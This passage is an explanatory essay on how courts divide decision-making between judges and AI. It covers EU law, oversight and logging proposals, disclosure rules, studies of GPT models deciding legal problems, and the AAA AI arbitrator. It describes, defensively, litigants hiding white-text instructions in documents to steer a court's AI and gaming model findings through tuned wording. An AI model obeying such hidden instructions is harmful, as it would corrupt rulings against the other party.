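The AI Act regulates AI tools but largely leaves courts to decide how to divide work between judges and AI. It classifies tools that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case as high-risk, which brings duties but does not prohibit their use. Recital 61 states that AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals, which precede the articles, help courts interpret them but create no duties of their own.

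Article 14, the binding rule on human oversight, requires makers of a high-risk system to design it so that the people in charge can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires the court using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a judge to form a view before reading the draft. The judge who signed for $6,000 had the power to reject the draft and may have known about automation bias.

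The Act's classification of tools comes closer to the view. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement, such as approving the output, has no effect on whether a system's intended purpose puts it on the high-risk list. The guidelines also treat linked tools as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision. A program that only extracts facts from claims might qualify for an exemption as preparatory work, but it would lose it once linked to tools that find similar cases and suggest text for the ruling.

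These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. In Italy, the delay also extends the period in which the ministry can authorise AI court by court.

### Where preparation ends

Critics object that nobody can separate preparing a decision from making it. Galgani considers every attempt to do so uncertain and unrealistic. He quotes Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on judicial independence, who wrote in 2025 that it is "extremely difficult to draw a line" between tools that only assist judges and tools that can interfere with their decisions. The argument from micro-judgments strengthens this objection. If the order in which a judge reads the filings shapes the ruling, a program that sorts the filings shapes it too. Reserving every such choice for the judge would exclude most court software and most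 law clerks.

The European Commission's examples suggest that a small change in what a tool does can make it high-risk. Its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats a tool that searches case law by keyword or area of law as an ordinary search engine, but a tool that picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case as high-risk. Software that transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but it could be if it also selects the key arguments. Galgani finds these boundaries subtle and unconvincing. Campo and Gaston (2026), who study the staff offices that support Italian judges, sort the staff's tasks into highly automatable work, work under mixed supervision and work that cannot be automated. The disputes arise over the work under mixed supervision.

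Strict rules could also push judges to use AI in secret. Galgani thinks this would happen if AI were confined to clerical work, because a ministry can control the systems it installs but has little control over the chatbot on a judge's own phone. A judge who hides this use cannot ask a colleague whether the AI's answer looks right.

Some American judges avoid the problem by drawing the line according to what is at stake. The R Street Institute reports that Judges Allison Goddard, who co-wrote the Sedona guidelines, and Xavier Rodriguez use AI to search records, summarise testimony and prepare questions, but not for decisions such as bail or child custody. Similarly, a framework from the National Center for State Courts rules out automated decisions about imprisonment, family relations and health, and puts drafting opinions in a moderate category that requires active checks for accuracy. This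 line is much easier to apply, but it doesn't protect the homeowner, because a $2,500 dispute falls on the permitted side and courts have the most reason to automate small claims.

### The SCHUFA test

The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with the argument that a machine only prepares a decision that a human makes. In case C-634/21, a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision.

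The court disagreed in December 2023, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have left a gap in the law's protection, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

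This reasoning could let supporters of reserved tasks avoid the objection by asking how strongly the human relied on the machine, rather than sorting tasks into preparation and decision. In a court, the software's draft would count as the decision if judges nearly always signed what it proposed.

That step calls for caution. The gap that worried the Court of Justice is narrower in a courtroom, where the judge must give reasons and the loser can usually appeal. Data protection law applies to courts, but the authorities that enforce it have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial role. Data protection law also allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so even if the homeowner won completely on this point, she might gain only the right to have a human review the decision.

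The larger difficulty is that judges might sign 98% of drafts because they defer to the software or because 98% of the drafts are right, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which. A court would need to know what judges do with the drafts that are wrong, and effective control depends on that in any case.

### Three tasks

A list of reserved tasks works worst for summarising evidence. The Commission's examples place a tool that builds a timeline from the documents outside the high-risk category, on the ground that it organises material without evaluating it. Yet a timeline that leaves out the homeowner's email has in effect evaluated the evidence, even though it contains no opinion. Banning such timelines would burden courts with enormous files. It would be more sensible to let software index the file but require the judge to read the documents on every disputed point. The guidance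 for England and Wales already requires something close to this.

The timing of a list of issues matters more than its content. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that identifies and summarises the relevant legal aspects of a case is likely to be high-risk. A tool that compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft does not address can qualify for an exemption, as long as it does not suggest the answers. Both tools produce a list of questions, but the second does so only after the judge has written a draft. In the roofer's case, an early list that omits the chance to repair may lead the judge away from the point that decides the deduction. A list produced after the draft can only add to what the judge already thought of, and might well include the question of why the draft never mentions the email.

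Supporters most want to reserve the drafting of reasons for the judge, and they have a strong case. The Commission regards systems that draft small-claims decisions as too close to the decision itself to qualify for any exemption. But drafting covers two kinds of help. In Schlegel's method, the judge settles the result and the reasons, and the software supplies the wording. If the judge supplies only the result, the software also has to find reasons for it. The judge then no longer tests the reasoning by writing it out, because a language model can produce a fluent opinion even when the reasoning is poor. In an automated proceeding, the software supplies the result as well.

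### A line drawn by order

Supporters can therefore concede that no list of tasks separates preparation from decision, and instead require the judge to work in a set order. The judge first reads the documents on the disputed points and reaches a provisional result with the main reasons, and only then opens the machine's draft. The decision in T-323 depended on this order, and the Commission's exemption for checking a judge's own draft follows the same logic. The order also addresses close cases, because the judge has chosen between $6,000 and $3,500 before seeing the software's draft. Some cases remain borderline, such as a judge who forms the provisional view from an AI summary, but the rule can be useful without settling all of them, and an automated proceeding clearly violates it.

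The order of these steps is also easier to verify than the judge's independence of mind. A judge could enter two or three sentences about their first instinct in the court's system before the draft becomes visible. Dominguez Braswell proposes something similar but warns that recording a first instinct might harden it, and that the record would need the same protection as a judge's private notes. Under pressure, a judge could also type a perfunctory sentence just to unlock the draft.

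Having the judge decide first, like careful review, uses up most of the time that an automated proceeding would save. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the case. If the homeowner disputes the bill and the evidence conflicts, someone has to choose whom to believe, and she has a fair claim that a judge should do it. If both sides agree on the facts and the law allows only one answer, there is much less reason to require the judge to decide first, because a judge who reviews carefully will sign the same ruling.

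## The view that control depends on records, disclosure and the parties' chance to object

Even if a rule required judges to decide before they read the software's draft, the homeowner could not tell from the ruling whether the judge had read all forty attachments or skimmed the draft and signed it. She cannot ask the judge, and an appeals court normally has only the ruling and the case file. This matters more as courts work faster. AI-assisted tools in Argentina have increased case processing by nearly 300%, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*.

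Some lawyers and scholars therefore think a court should record what the software received and produced, tell the parties and let them object, so that control does not depend on how carefully one judge works in private. The homeowner wrote the email and knows why it matters. If she saw a draft stating that the roofer had no chance to make repairs, she could point out the mistake in a minute, while the judge might need hours to find it.

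Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, base litigants' rights to an explanation of a court's AI on their ability to contest it. On this view, a technical account of how language models work would not help the homeowner, who needs to know which documents the software used and what findings it produced from them.

Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's expert on judicial independence, doubts that a judge's own checks are enough and writes of a "myth of verification" in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*. She argues that a judge cannot easily look inside a model to find out whether flawed or discriminatory data influenced its output, and that a judge who repeats the tool's work by hand loses the time it was supposed to save. She recommends that courts publish key information about their AI systems so that people can bring legal challenges and civil society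 can monitor the systems. She wants this in addition to access to a human judge, which she considers part of the right to an independent tribunal.

### What a log can show

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, the paper that suggested AI could manage repetitive small claims, contains a detailed plan for such records. The court would keep the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, its intermediate reasoning steps and outputs, and the results of any checks the software ran on its own answer. The parties and the appeals court could examine all of this. The prompt matters because small changes in its wording can produce very different answers. Different models can also produce different answers to the same prompt, and the paper compares choosing a model to an expert witness's choice of a scientific instrument, which the other side may question.

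In the roofer's case, such a log could have shown the court why the draft wrongly states that the roofer had no chance to make repairs. The draft itself does not show the cause. If the email was a scan that the software could not read, the log would show thirty-nine documents with text and one without. If the software read the email but the retrieval step did not pass it to the language model, the email would be missing from the list of retrieved passages. If the model received the email but did not use it, the email would be on that list. The court could fix an unreadable scan with a better scanner, but a model's failure to use evidence it received would be a reason to stop using that model for this work.

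A log can also reveal text hidden from human readers. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges in England and Wales about "white text", words that a party hides in a document, for example in white type on a white page, to give instructions to an AI system. A judge who opened the roofer's invoice would not see the hidden sentence, but anyone who checked a log of the text the model received would.

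*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* sketches a small-claims system that would leave a record an ordinary person could follow. A language model extracts facts from the parties' documents and attaches a source and a confidence score to each. A separate program then applies legal rules that people have written out in advance, and lists the rules it applied, in order, with the facts each one used. In the roofer's case, the list would include "opportunity to repair", one of the paper's own examples of a finding, with nothing from the homeowner beside it, and she could respond to that without a lawyer. But someone has to write out every rule and exception by hand, which the paper calls a monumental undertaking in complex areas of law.

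Logs are limited as evidence because the "reasoning steps" in them are also text that the model generated, and may not reflect how it reached its answer. They contain even less about the judge. A timestamp showing that the judge approved the draft forty seconds after opening it would give the homeowner the evidence from inside chambers that the Canadian test on copied judgments requires. But a gap of forty minutes would prove little, since the judge could have been doing something else during that time.

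A record can show that there is a problem without showing its cause. Poland uses software that is supposed to assign cases to judges at random, but Satterthwaite reports that a single draw gave one judge 56 cases and others few or none. The result looked wrong, but the authorities had not published the source code, so it was hard to tell whether the system was open to error or manipulation, and a Warsaw court took the matter to the EU's Court of Justice in 2025. Private companies also withhold source code. Evidence from ShotSpotter, an AI system that detects gunfire, has featured in 200 American criminal cases, while its developers kept the source code from scrutiny as a trade secret. A court that buys drafting software would need a contract that gives it the right to the logs.

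A court could use logs from thousands of cases to find out what judges do with drafts that are wrong, which the SCHUFA reasoning leaves open. It could take a random sample of the drafts that judges signed unchanged, ask other judges to decide those cases from the file, and count the errors in the signed drafts.

The same records could damage judicial independence. According to Satterthwaite, AI tools in Chinese courts monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. She also cites the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges may face reprisals for departing from a recommendation. So a log that managers introduce to catch judges who accept AI output too readily could discourage judges from rejecting it. The risk is smaller if the judiciary, rather than a ministry, keeps the logs and opens an individual judge's entries only for an appeal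 or a complaint.

### Approved tools and compulsory training

A court can keep logs only of software it controls, so it cannot log a chatbot on a judge's own phone. This is one reason to restrict the tools judges may use, as New York's courts did in October 2025. The interim policy in New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) covers all court work by every judge and employee, on any device. They may use only the generative AI products on an approved list, and they must complete a training course first and take further training later. Anyone who produces text with AI must review it thoroughly and correct it. The training requirement and the approved list were still in force in November 2026, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026).

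Several of these rules protect confidentiality more than accuracy. Nobody may upload a court filing to a public AI system, even if the filing is public, because a judge might later seal the case. Approval means a product is technologically safe to use, but it may still be unsuitable for a given task. The October 2025 list included the free version of ChatGPT and a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, although the policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and legal writing. A judge could therefore complete the training, use an approved product and still draft a ruling with a tool the policy considers unsuitable for that work. An approval process aimed at accuracy would test each tool on real case files and publish how often its summaries left out something important.

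Such rules also depend on people following them. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, attributed the invented case law in one of his orders to a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without authorisation, the Queens Daily Eagle reports. Compulsory training removes the excuse of ignorance, but knowing about automation bias may not be enough to resist it.

Most places do not require disclosure. Lack of training was part of the background to UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals, but sources differ on what the 9% figure from its survey of judicial operators measures. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* describes it as the share of respondents with AI training, whereas Satterthwaite describes it as the share whose organisation had issued guidelines on AI.

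### Sorting uses by risk

New York's rules treat a judge who shortens a speech and a judge who drafts a ruling much alike. The National Center for State Courts' *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) instead ties the amount of human involvement to the risk of each use. The R Street Institute summarises its four levels:

| Risk | Examples | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Drafting emails, summarising meeting notes | Supervises |
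| Moderate | Drafting opinions, legal research | Actively verifies accuracy |
| High | Pretrial risk assessments, sentencing recommendations | Reviews and makes the final decision |
| Unacceptable | Automated decisions about imprisonment, family relations or health | Does not use AI |

The scheme helps keep a court from spreading its checking too thinly. It is weakest at the moderate level, which includes a draft ruling in the roofer's case. A judge could verify every statement of law in that draft without learning about the email.

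Later guidance from the National Center for State Courts is much stricter. It classes a use as unacceptable if even a first draft or assessment by AI could improperly influence the final decision, including subconsciously, and it puts judging witnesses' credibility in the same category. Taken literally, this would move most draft rulings from the second level (moderate) to the fourth (unacceptable), because a draft that names a winner could nearly always have that influence. A court could reconcile the two texts by keeping a draft at the moderate level if the judge had decided before the AI started writing, and treating it as unacceptable otherwise.

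A court could also set requirements besides human checking for each level of risk. For example, it might keep logs for everything above minimal risk and tell the parties whenever software has proposed findings of fact.

### Whether judges should tell the parties

Judges in England and Wales "are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary makes no exception for AI. New York's policy also does not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* argues instead that a judge whose ruling drew on an AI's draft or recommendation should tell both sides, and perhaps give them the AI's report.

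With UNESCO's support, Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a policy that requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Colombia's guidelines also require such disclosure. OlarteMoure reports that UNESCO's guidelines for courts include transparency and auditability among their 15 principles. But transparency can mean anything from publishing a list of the court's software to handing over a judge's prompts.

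There are good reasons to keep some of a judge's prompts secret. Judges who are testing a view need to be able to consider bad arguments without anyone holding it against them. In Schlegel's method, the judge asks the software for the best argument on each side, and a homeowner who saw only the request for the roofer's best argument might well suspect bias. If any prompt could turn up in an appeal, judges would ask fewer questions, or ask them on their own phones. Judges' conversations with their clerks stay private for similar reasons.

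Another objection to disclosure rules is that they only add a burden. The R Street Institute makes this argument about lawyers, reasoning that their duty to be candid and accurate is the same whether or not AI helped to draft a document. The federal court for northern Texas nevertheless requires a statement on the first page of any AI-assisted filing. New York discourages such requirements. A rule announced by the New York State Unified Court System (2026), in effect since 1 June 2026, does not require lawyers to disclose AI use but does require them to review carefully what they file. The R Street Institute's reasoning suggests that if judges answer for every word of their rulings, it should not matter where the words came from.

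The argument is weaker for judges than for lawyers, because no opponent reads a draft that goes straight from the software to the judge. In an example from Satterthwaite, police may identify a suspect with facial recognition, and the prosecution may then rely at trial only on a witness who picked the same person from a set of photographs. The defence cannot challenge the software because the court's record never mentions it.

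The English guidance is also one-sided. A judge who suspects that a litigant without a lawyer has used a chatbot may ask about it and about what checks the litigant made, but the guidance does not provide for the litigant to ask the judge similar questions.

Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* offers a compromise in which courts would publish what their AI products can do and what limits apply to them. Individual judges would consider disclosure when their use of AI goes beyond what litigants might reasonably expect. By that test, a judge need not mention using AI to search for case law. The judge would consider disclosing that software picked the winner before the judge opened the file, because few homeowners would expect that.

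The compromise can go further, because the secrecy of deliberation does not cover everything in the log. That secrecy protects the judge's thinking, but in an automated proceeding the draft exists before the judge has thought about the case. The draft is more like a court-appointed expert's report, which the parties can normally read and dispute. The judge's own prompts, notes and first instincts could stay private, or go only to an appeals court with a specific reason to see them.

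Even so, showing the parties the whole draft could make automation bias worse. If they know that the software proposed $6,000, a judge who awards $3,500 can expect the roofer to quote the draft on appeal. Satterthwaite cites a 2023 UNESCO toolkit which warns that judges may start writing reasons to justify departing from the system's result, instead of reasons for their own. It would then be easier to agree with the draft. Courts could avoid this by sending the parties the software's list of documents and its findings of fact without the proposed outcome.

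### A chance to respond before the ruling

How much disclosure helps the homeowner depends on when she receives it. If she first learns about the AI from the ruling, she can only appeal, and with $2,500 at stake she may not. If the court sends her the findings before it rules and gives her, say, ten days to respond, she can reply with one sentence and a copy of the email. Some California trial courts already post tentative rulings before a hearing, so lawyers there are used to contesting a decision before it is final.

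Her reply has to reach the judge directly, because a software summary of it could omit the email again. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* proposes that an objection should lead a human judge to reconsider the issue in full.

Courts may not need new rules to protect the parties' chance to object. In the Australian state of Victoria, the Supreme Court and the Magistrates' Court expect to deal with many AI issues case by case under existing principles such as procedural fairness, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. Procedural fairness already gives parties a chance to answer the material against them. But a party who doesn't know that the judge used AI has no reason to invoke that principle, so judges would still need some duty to disclose their use of AI.

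A right to respond also takes up the court's time. Parties can reply to every notice, and a party who sees unfavourable findings has little reason to keep the reply short, particularly when a chatbot will write twenty pages of objections for free. A court could insist that each objection name a finding and the document that contradicts it. That would work well for the missing email, but badly if the draft addressed the wrong question, because there may then be no single finding to attack.

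Some parties will make better use of the chance to object than others. Satterthwaite points out that specialist legal AI is affordable mainly for big firms, and that sophisticated users could exploit language models' vulnerability to manipulation. A roofing company that sues fifty customers a year could compare the results of fifty cases and learn which invoice wording leads to favourable findings, while a homeowner it sues would see the findings in only one.

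The chance to object is no safeguard if nobody replies. In a default judgment, the defendant has already ignored the claim, and a second letter from the court probably won't change that. Nor will the parties object to a mistake that neither of them notices, such as a draft's citation of a repealed statute. In these cases, the court still relies on the judge to catch errors.

### How people rate a human check

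Recent experiments suggest that the public might not see much difference between a court that introduces these measures in earnest and one that does just enough to look accountable. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments (N = 7,651) in which people evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to an abstract of an earlier version from ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, the researchers assigned participants at random and, where a human judge was involved, also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

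People saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than decisions by a human. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap. It did so fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In the earlier version, which had more than 4,800 observations, Black participants also rated the robot court as less fair than the human one, but by a smaller margin than White participants.

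Written reasons have a similar effect. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found, with data from 4,250 participants in three scenarios of public decision-making, that reasons specific to the individual case largely closed the fairness gap between human and AI decisions.

Fairness ratings don't show whether a ruling was right or whether the reviewer caught any errors. The participants were also rating other people's cases, and a litigant who had just lost $2,500 might scrutinize a brief review more closely. It is also unclear why a brief review satisfied the participants. They may trust judges to spot a problem quickly, or they may have paid little attention to how long the judge took.

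Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. Their results raise doubts about the weaker kinds of disclosure. A line in the ruling saying that a judge had reviewed the AI's draft would probably reassure the homeowner whether the review took an hour or a minute. Reasons that mention her roof, photographs and repair bill would probably reassure her too, but a language model can write such reasons without having received the email. A list of the thirty-nine documents that the software was able to read would reassure her less, but it would give her something to object to.

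## The view that a machine may decide first and a human review on challenge

If the homeowner's objection catches the missing email, a judge may not need to read drafts that nobody objects to. Under the most permissive view, the software's ruling would bind the roofer and the homeowner unless one of them challenged it within a set time, and a judge would open the file only if one of them did.

### The case for letting the machine go first

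The argument for this view begins with the courts' workload. National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025), an unsigned opinion article, reports that American courts receive 66 million filings a year, or about 120 a minute, while their staff shrinks. A judge with a few minutes for each case cannot give it the attention that the other three views assume. Without a machine's ruling this week, the homeowner may wait until next year for a hurried ruling from a judge.

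Judges also make mistakes. New York law lets judges consider only the risk of flight when setting bail. *Judge AI* discusses a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a statistical model predicted this risk much better than judges did. The researchers estimated that using the model could cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Another argument is that a human with the final say can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose software decides 95 of every 100 cases correctly and a judge reviews them all. If the judge corrects three of the five wrong drafts but spoils four of the 95 right ones, the court issues 94 correct rulings instead of 95 and has also used the judge's time. In general, if the software is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong drafts and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, review improves the results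 only when (1 − *p*)*c* > *ps*. If *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.6, the reviewer must spoil fewer than about 3.2% of the right drafts. If *p* is 0.99 and *c* is unchanged, the limit is about 0.6%.

These invented numbers illustrate why supporters want judges to review only challenged rulings. If parties mostly challenge wrong rulings, a judge who sees only those cases has many more errors to correct and fewer correct rulings to overturn by mistake.

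The best-known early statement of this view is "Chief Justice Robots" (2019), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh. Volokh argued that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions, not how it produces them. Experts would compare its opinions with human judges' without knowing which were which. If they found the AI's at least as persuasive as the average human's, Volokh saw no good reason to refuse it the job. The test looks weaker now that language models write fluently. An expert who never saw the homeowner's email might find the $6,000 draft entirely persuasive.

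Most recent advocates do not go as far as Volokh. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, divides judicial fairness into six parts and rates AI highly on five: accuracy, fidelity to the law, lack of a personal stake, emotional discipline and productivity. Ehrlich says AI lacks the sixth, conscience, which lets a judge recognize that a legally correct result is unacceptable and look for a lawful way to avoid it. Ehrlich, who argues appeals in California, therefore wants AI to write tentative rulings that the parties can challenge before human judges. An appeals court in Riverside already sends the parties a tentative opinion in every case and hears argument a month or two later. Ehrlich has heard its judges discuss the tentative opinion as though none of them had written it.

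Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argued for an AI arbitrator while she was president of the American Arbitration Association, a leading provider of private dispute resolution. In the association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, she called innovation "no longer optional" as demand for accessible justice grows. The arbitrator keeps a human involved in every case. The AI company Clio has since recruited her to run its business with courts, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

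Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, come closer to the pure version of this view. In *Judge AI*, they imagine AI resolving certain low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically and society agrees that they should. Human judges could review the decisions. Their two experiments are also the main evidence that AI could decide such disputes.

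### The war-crimes appeal

Both experiments reuse problems that other researchers had given to American federal judges. The first is a simulated appeal adapted from a real case at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military chief had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

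Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the problem, gave it to 31 judges and varied the precedent and the defendant's attitude. Some judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant either regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but in Spamann and Klöhn's view the defendant's attitude was not. The judges showed no significant tendency to follow the precedent, but they upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic.

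Posner and Saran gave the same problem to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, 25 times in each of the four versions. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent supported the conviction, and less often when it did not. The defendant's attitude made no significant difference. The model and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while most of the judges reversed it. Law students who had worked on the same problem decided much as the model did.

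However, GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than this may suggest. The estimates in *Judge AI* imply that it still upheld the conviction in about three quarters of the runs where the precedent favoured reversal. That was not necessarily a mistake, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding, but the students responded to it more strongly. GPT-4o also worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long. But three of the 31 judges gave reasons that supported the opposite result to the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did.

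The two researchers then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but it still treated the defendant's remorse as irrelevant. Most of the other models they tested also decided more like the students than like the judges, although a few responded to sympathy.

### The car accident

Critics of the first experiment objected that a war-crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's ordinary work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore repeated a study by Klerman and Spamann, in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law at the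 time capped such damages at $250,000.

The expected answer depended on where the court sat. A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and use the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a flexible standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. The accident always happened in one of the two states while both people lived in the other, so the rule and the standard always led to opposite answers. The designers also varied which of the two people deserved more sympathy, which made eight versions.

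The study counted as an error any answer other than the one its design treated as legally correct. By that measure, the judges were right 52% of the time. GPT-5 was right in all 200 of its runs, 25 for each version, and Posner and Saran found its written reasons clear and accurate every time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or the model.

The judges' low score comes largely from South Dakota, which accounted for 48 of the 61 judges and 26 of their 29 errors. Posner and Saran doubt that all 26 were errors, because the South Dakota standard lets a court weigh other connections to each state. Ten of the 13 judges who had the fixed Wyoming rule followed it, which is much better than chance, though the group is small.

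Some of the errors were plain mistakes, though. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota cases, the judge treated the two people as living in different states, usually by looking at where they lived after the driver had moved away. Other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap. Only 31% of all the judges applied it, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46% of their cases. Two judges in Wyoming openly relied on a public-policy exception to avoid it.

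Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, while GPT-4o did so in 90% of its runs and GPT-4.1 in only 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, as though the law of the state where both people lived always applied. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the trend suggests that these would solve the problem easily.

### From following the law to judging well

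GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it can apply law to facts, but it is almost no evidence that it can find the facts. It received a complete set of findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the full text of every legal source they cited, so it only had to apply the law. The software in the roofer's case also did that well, but it reached the wrong result because it missed an email. If GPT-5 had received a finding that the roofer had no chance to make repairs, it would probably have awarded him the full $6,000.

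The 200 runs are also more like 200 answers from one person than answers from 200 judges, as Posner and Saran accept. The runs show that GPT-5 was consistent on this problem, but it might be less consistent on others. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), whom Posner and Saran cite, asked older models to decide hypothetical disputes and found that some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions when asked again.

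Legal scholars also disagree about whether a good judge always follows the law as written. Many, known as formalists, think so. Others, the legal realists, think judges sometimes depart from a rule for good reasons and that the law stays acceptable partly because they do. For example, the judges who avoided the damages cap when they worked on the problem in 2017 and 2018 may have misapplied the law at the time, but they were resisting a rule that the Kansas Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional in 2019.

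In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran reason that a model that decides like students must be a worse judge than a professional, unless students are better judges than professionals. This does not quite follow, because experienced judges could be better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's manner. In their later paper, they leave open whether models are becoming better or worse than human judges. They think human judges should keep ultimate control, because a consensus that a rule should apply mechanically may not last, and they urge caution in relying on these models for decisions.

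The experiments support letting the machine decide a debt claim first when the parties agree on the facts and a fixed rule applies. They offer much less support for this when the parties dispute whether an email arrived.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator shows how such a system might work. The association opened it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The association trained the software on its own past construction awards, with corrections from human experts. The roofer's dispute would qualify if both sides agreed to use the system.

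The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the current procedure. The roofer files a claim and pays $2,500, and the homeowner has ten business days to agree. Each side then uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else. The software summarises this material, and the parties check and comment on the summaries, so the homeowner could see whether they included her email. Filing a counterclaim for the $2,500 repair would cost her $2,500, which could put her off, although she could argue for a deduction in her defence without paying.

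The software also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's list, and the association must replace that person if either party objects on grounds such as bias. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the human then reviews and edits the software's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them. The law firm Dechert says the human directs the software to produce the analysis and a draft award. The human can approve, edit or rewrite any part of that draft, and normally must issue the award within five business days of the parties' deadline for comments.

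The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If the software summarised the homeowner's email correctly but ignored it in the analysis, only the human arbitrator could catch the mistake.

The American Arbitration Association insists that the software does not decide cases. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting any errors before issuing the award. But under the association's rules, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision". An earlier version of the rules had the human "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision, and the current version adds "revising as needed". How much the human decides in practice depends on how often arbitrators change the preliminary decisions and whether they catch the wrong ones.

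The system had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). There was therefore no record to check. The association advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, figures it attributed in October 2025 to early testing. It has also said that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would be a reduction of 40–50%, which does not match the advertised 20–25%.

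The restriction to documents excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out. If the roofer swore that the email never reached him, his case might no longer be suitable. The association planned to add other types of dispute in 2026 and expects to include consumer and employment cases eventually. In those cases, a company often writes the arbitration clause and the customer or worker simply signs it, so consent would be a weaker safeguard than it is between two construction firms.

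After the award, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Courts can set the award aside on a few grounds, such as bias or misconduct. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set an award aside.

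The AI arbitrator is therefore almost the opposite of review on challenge, because a human examines every case before the award and hardly anyone can reconsider the merits afterwards. If a court adopted the software without that human, it would need a much stronger right of challenge than arbitration offers. Courts may also have to decide whether the AI's "preliminary decision" breaks SB 574, the law California's governor signed in September 2026 to stop arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

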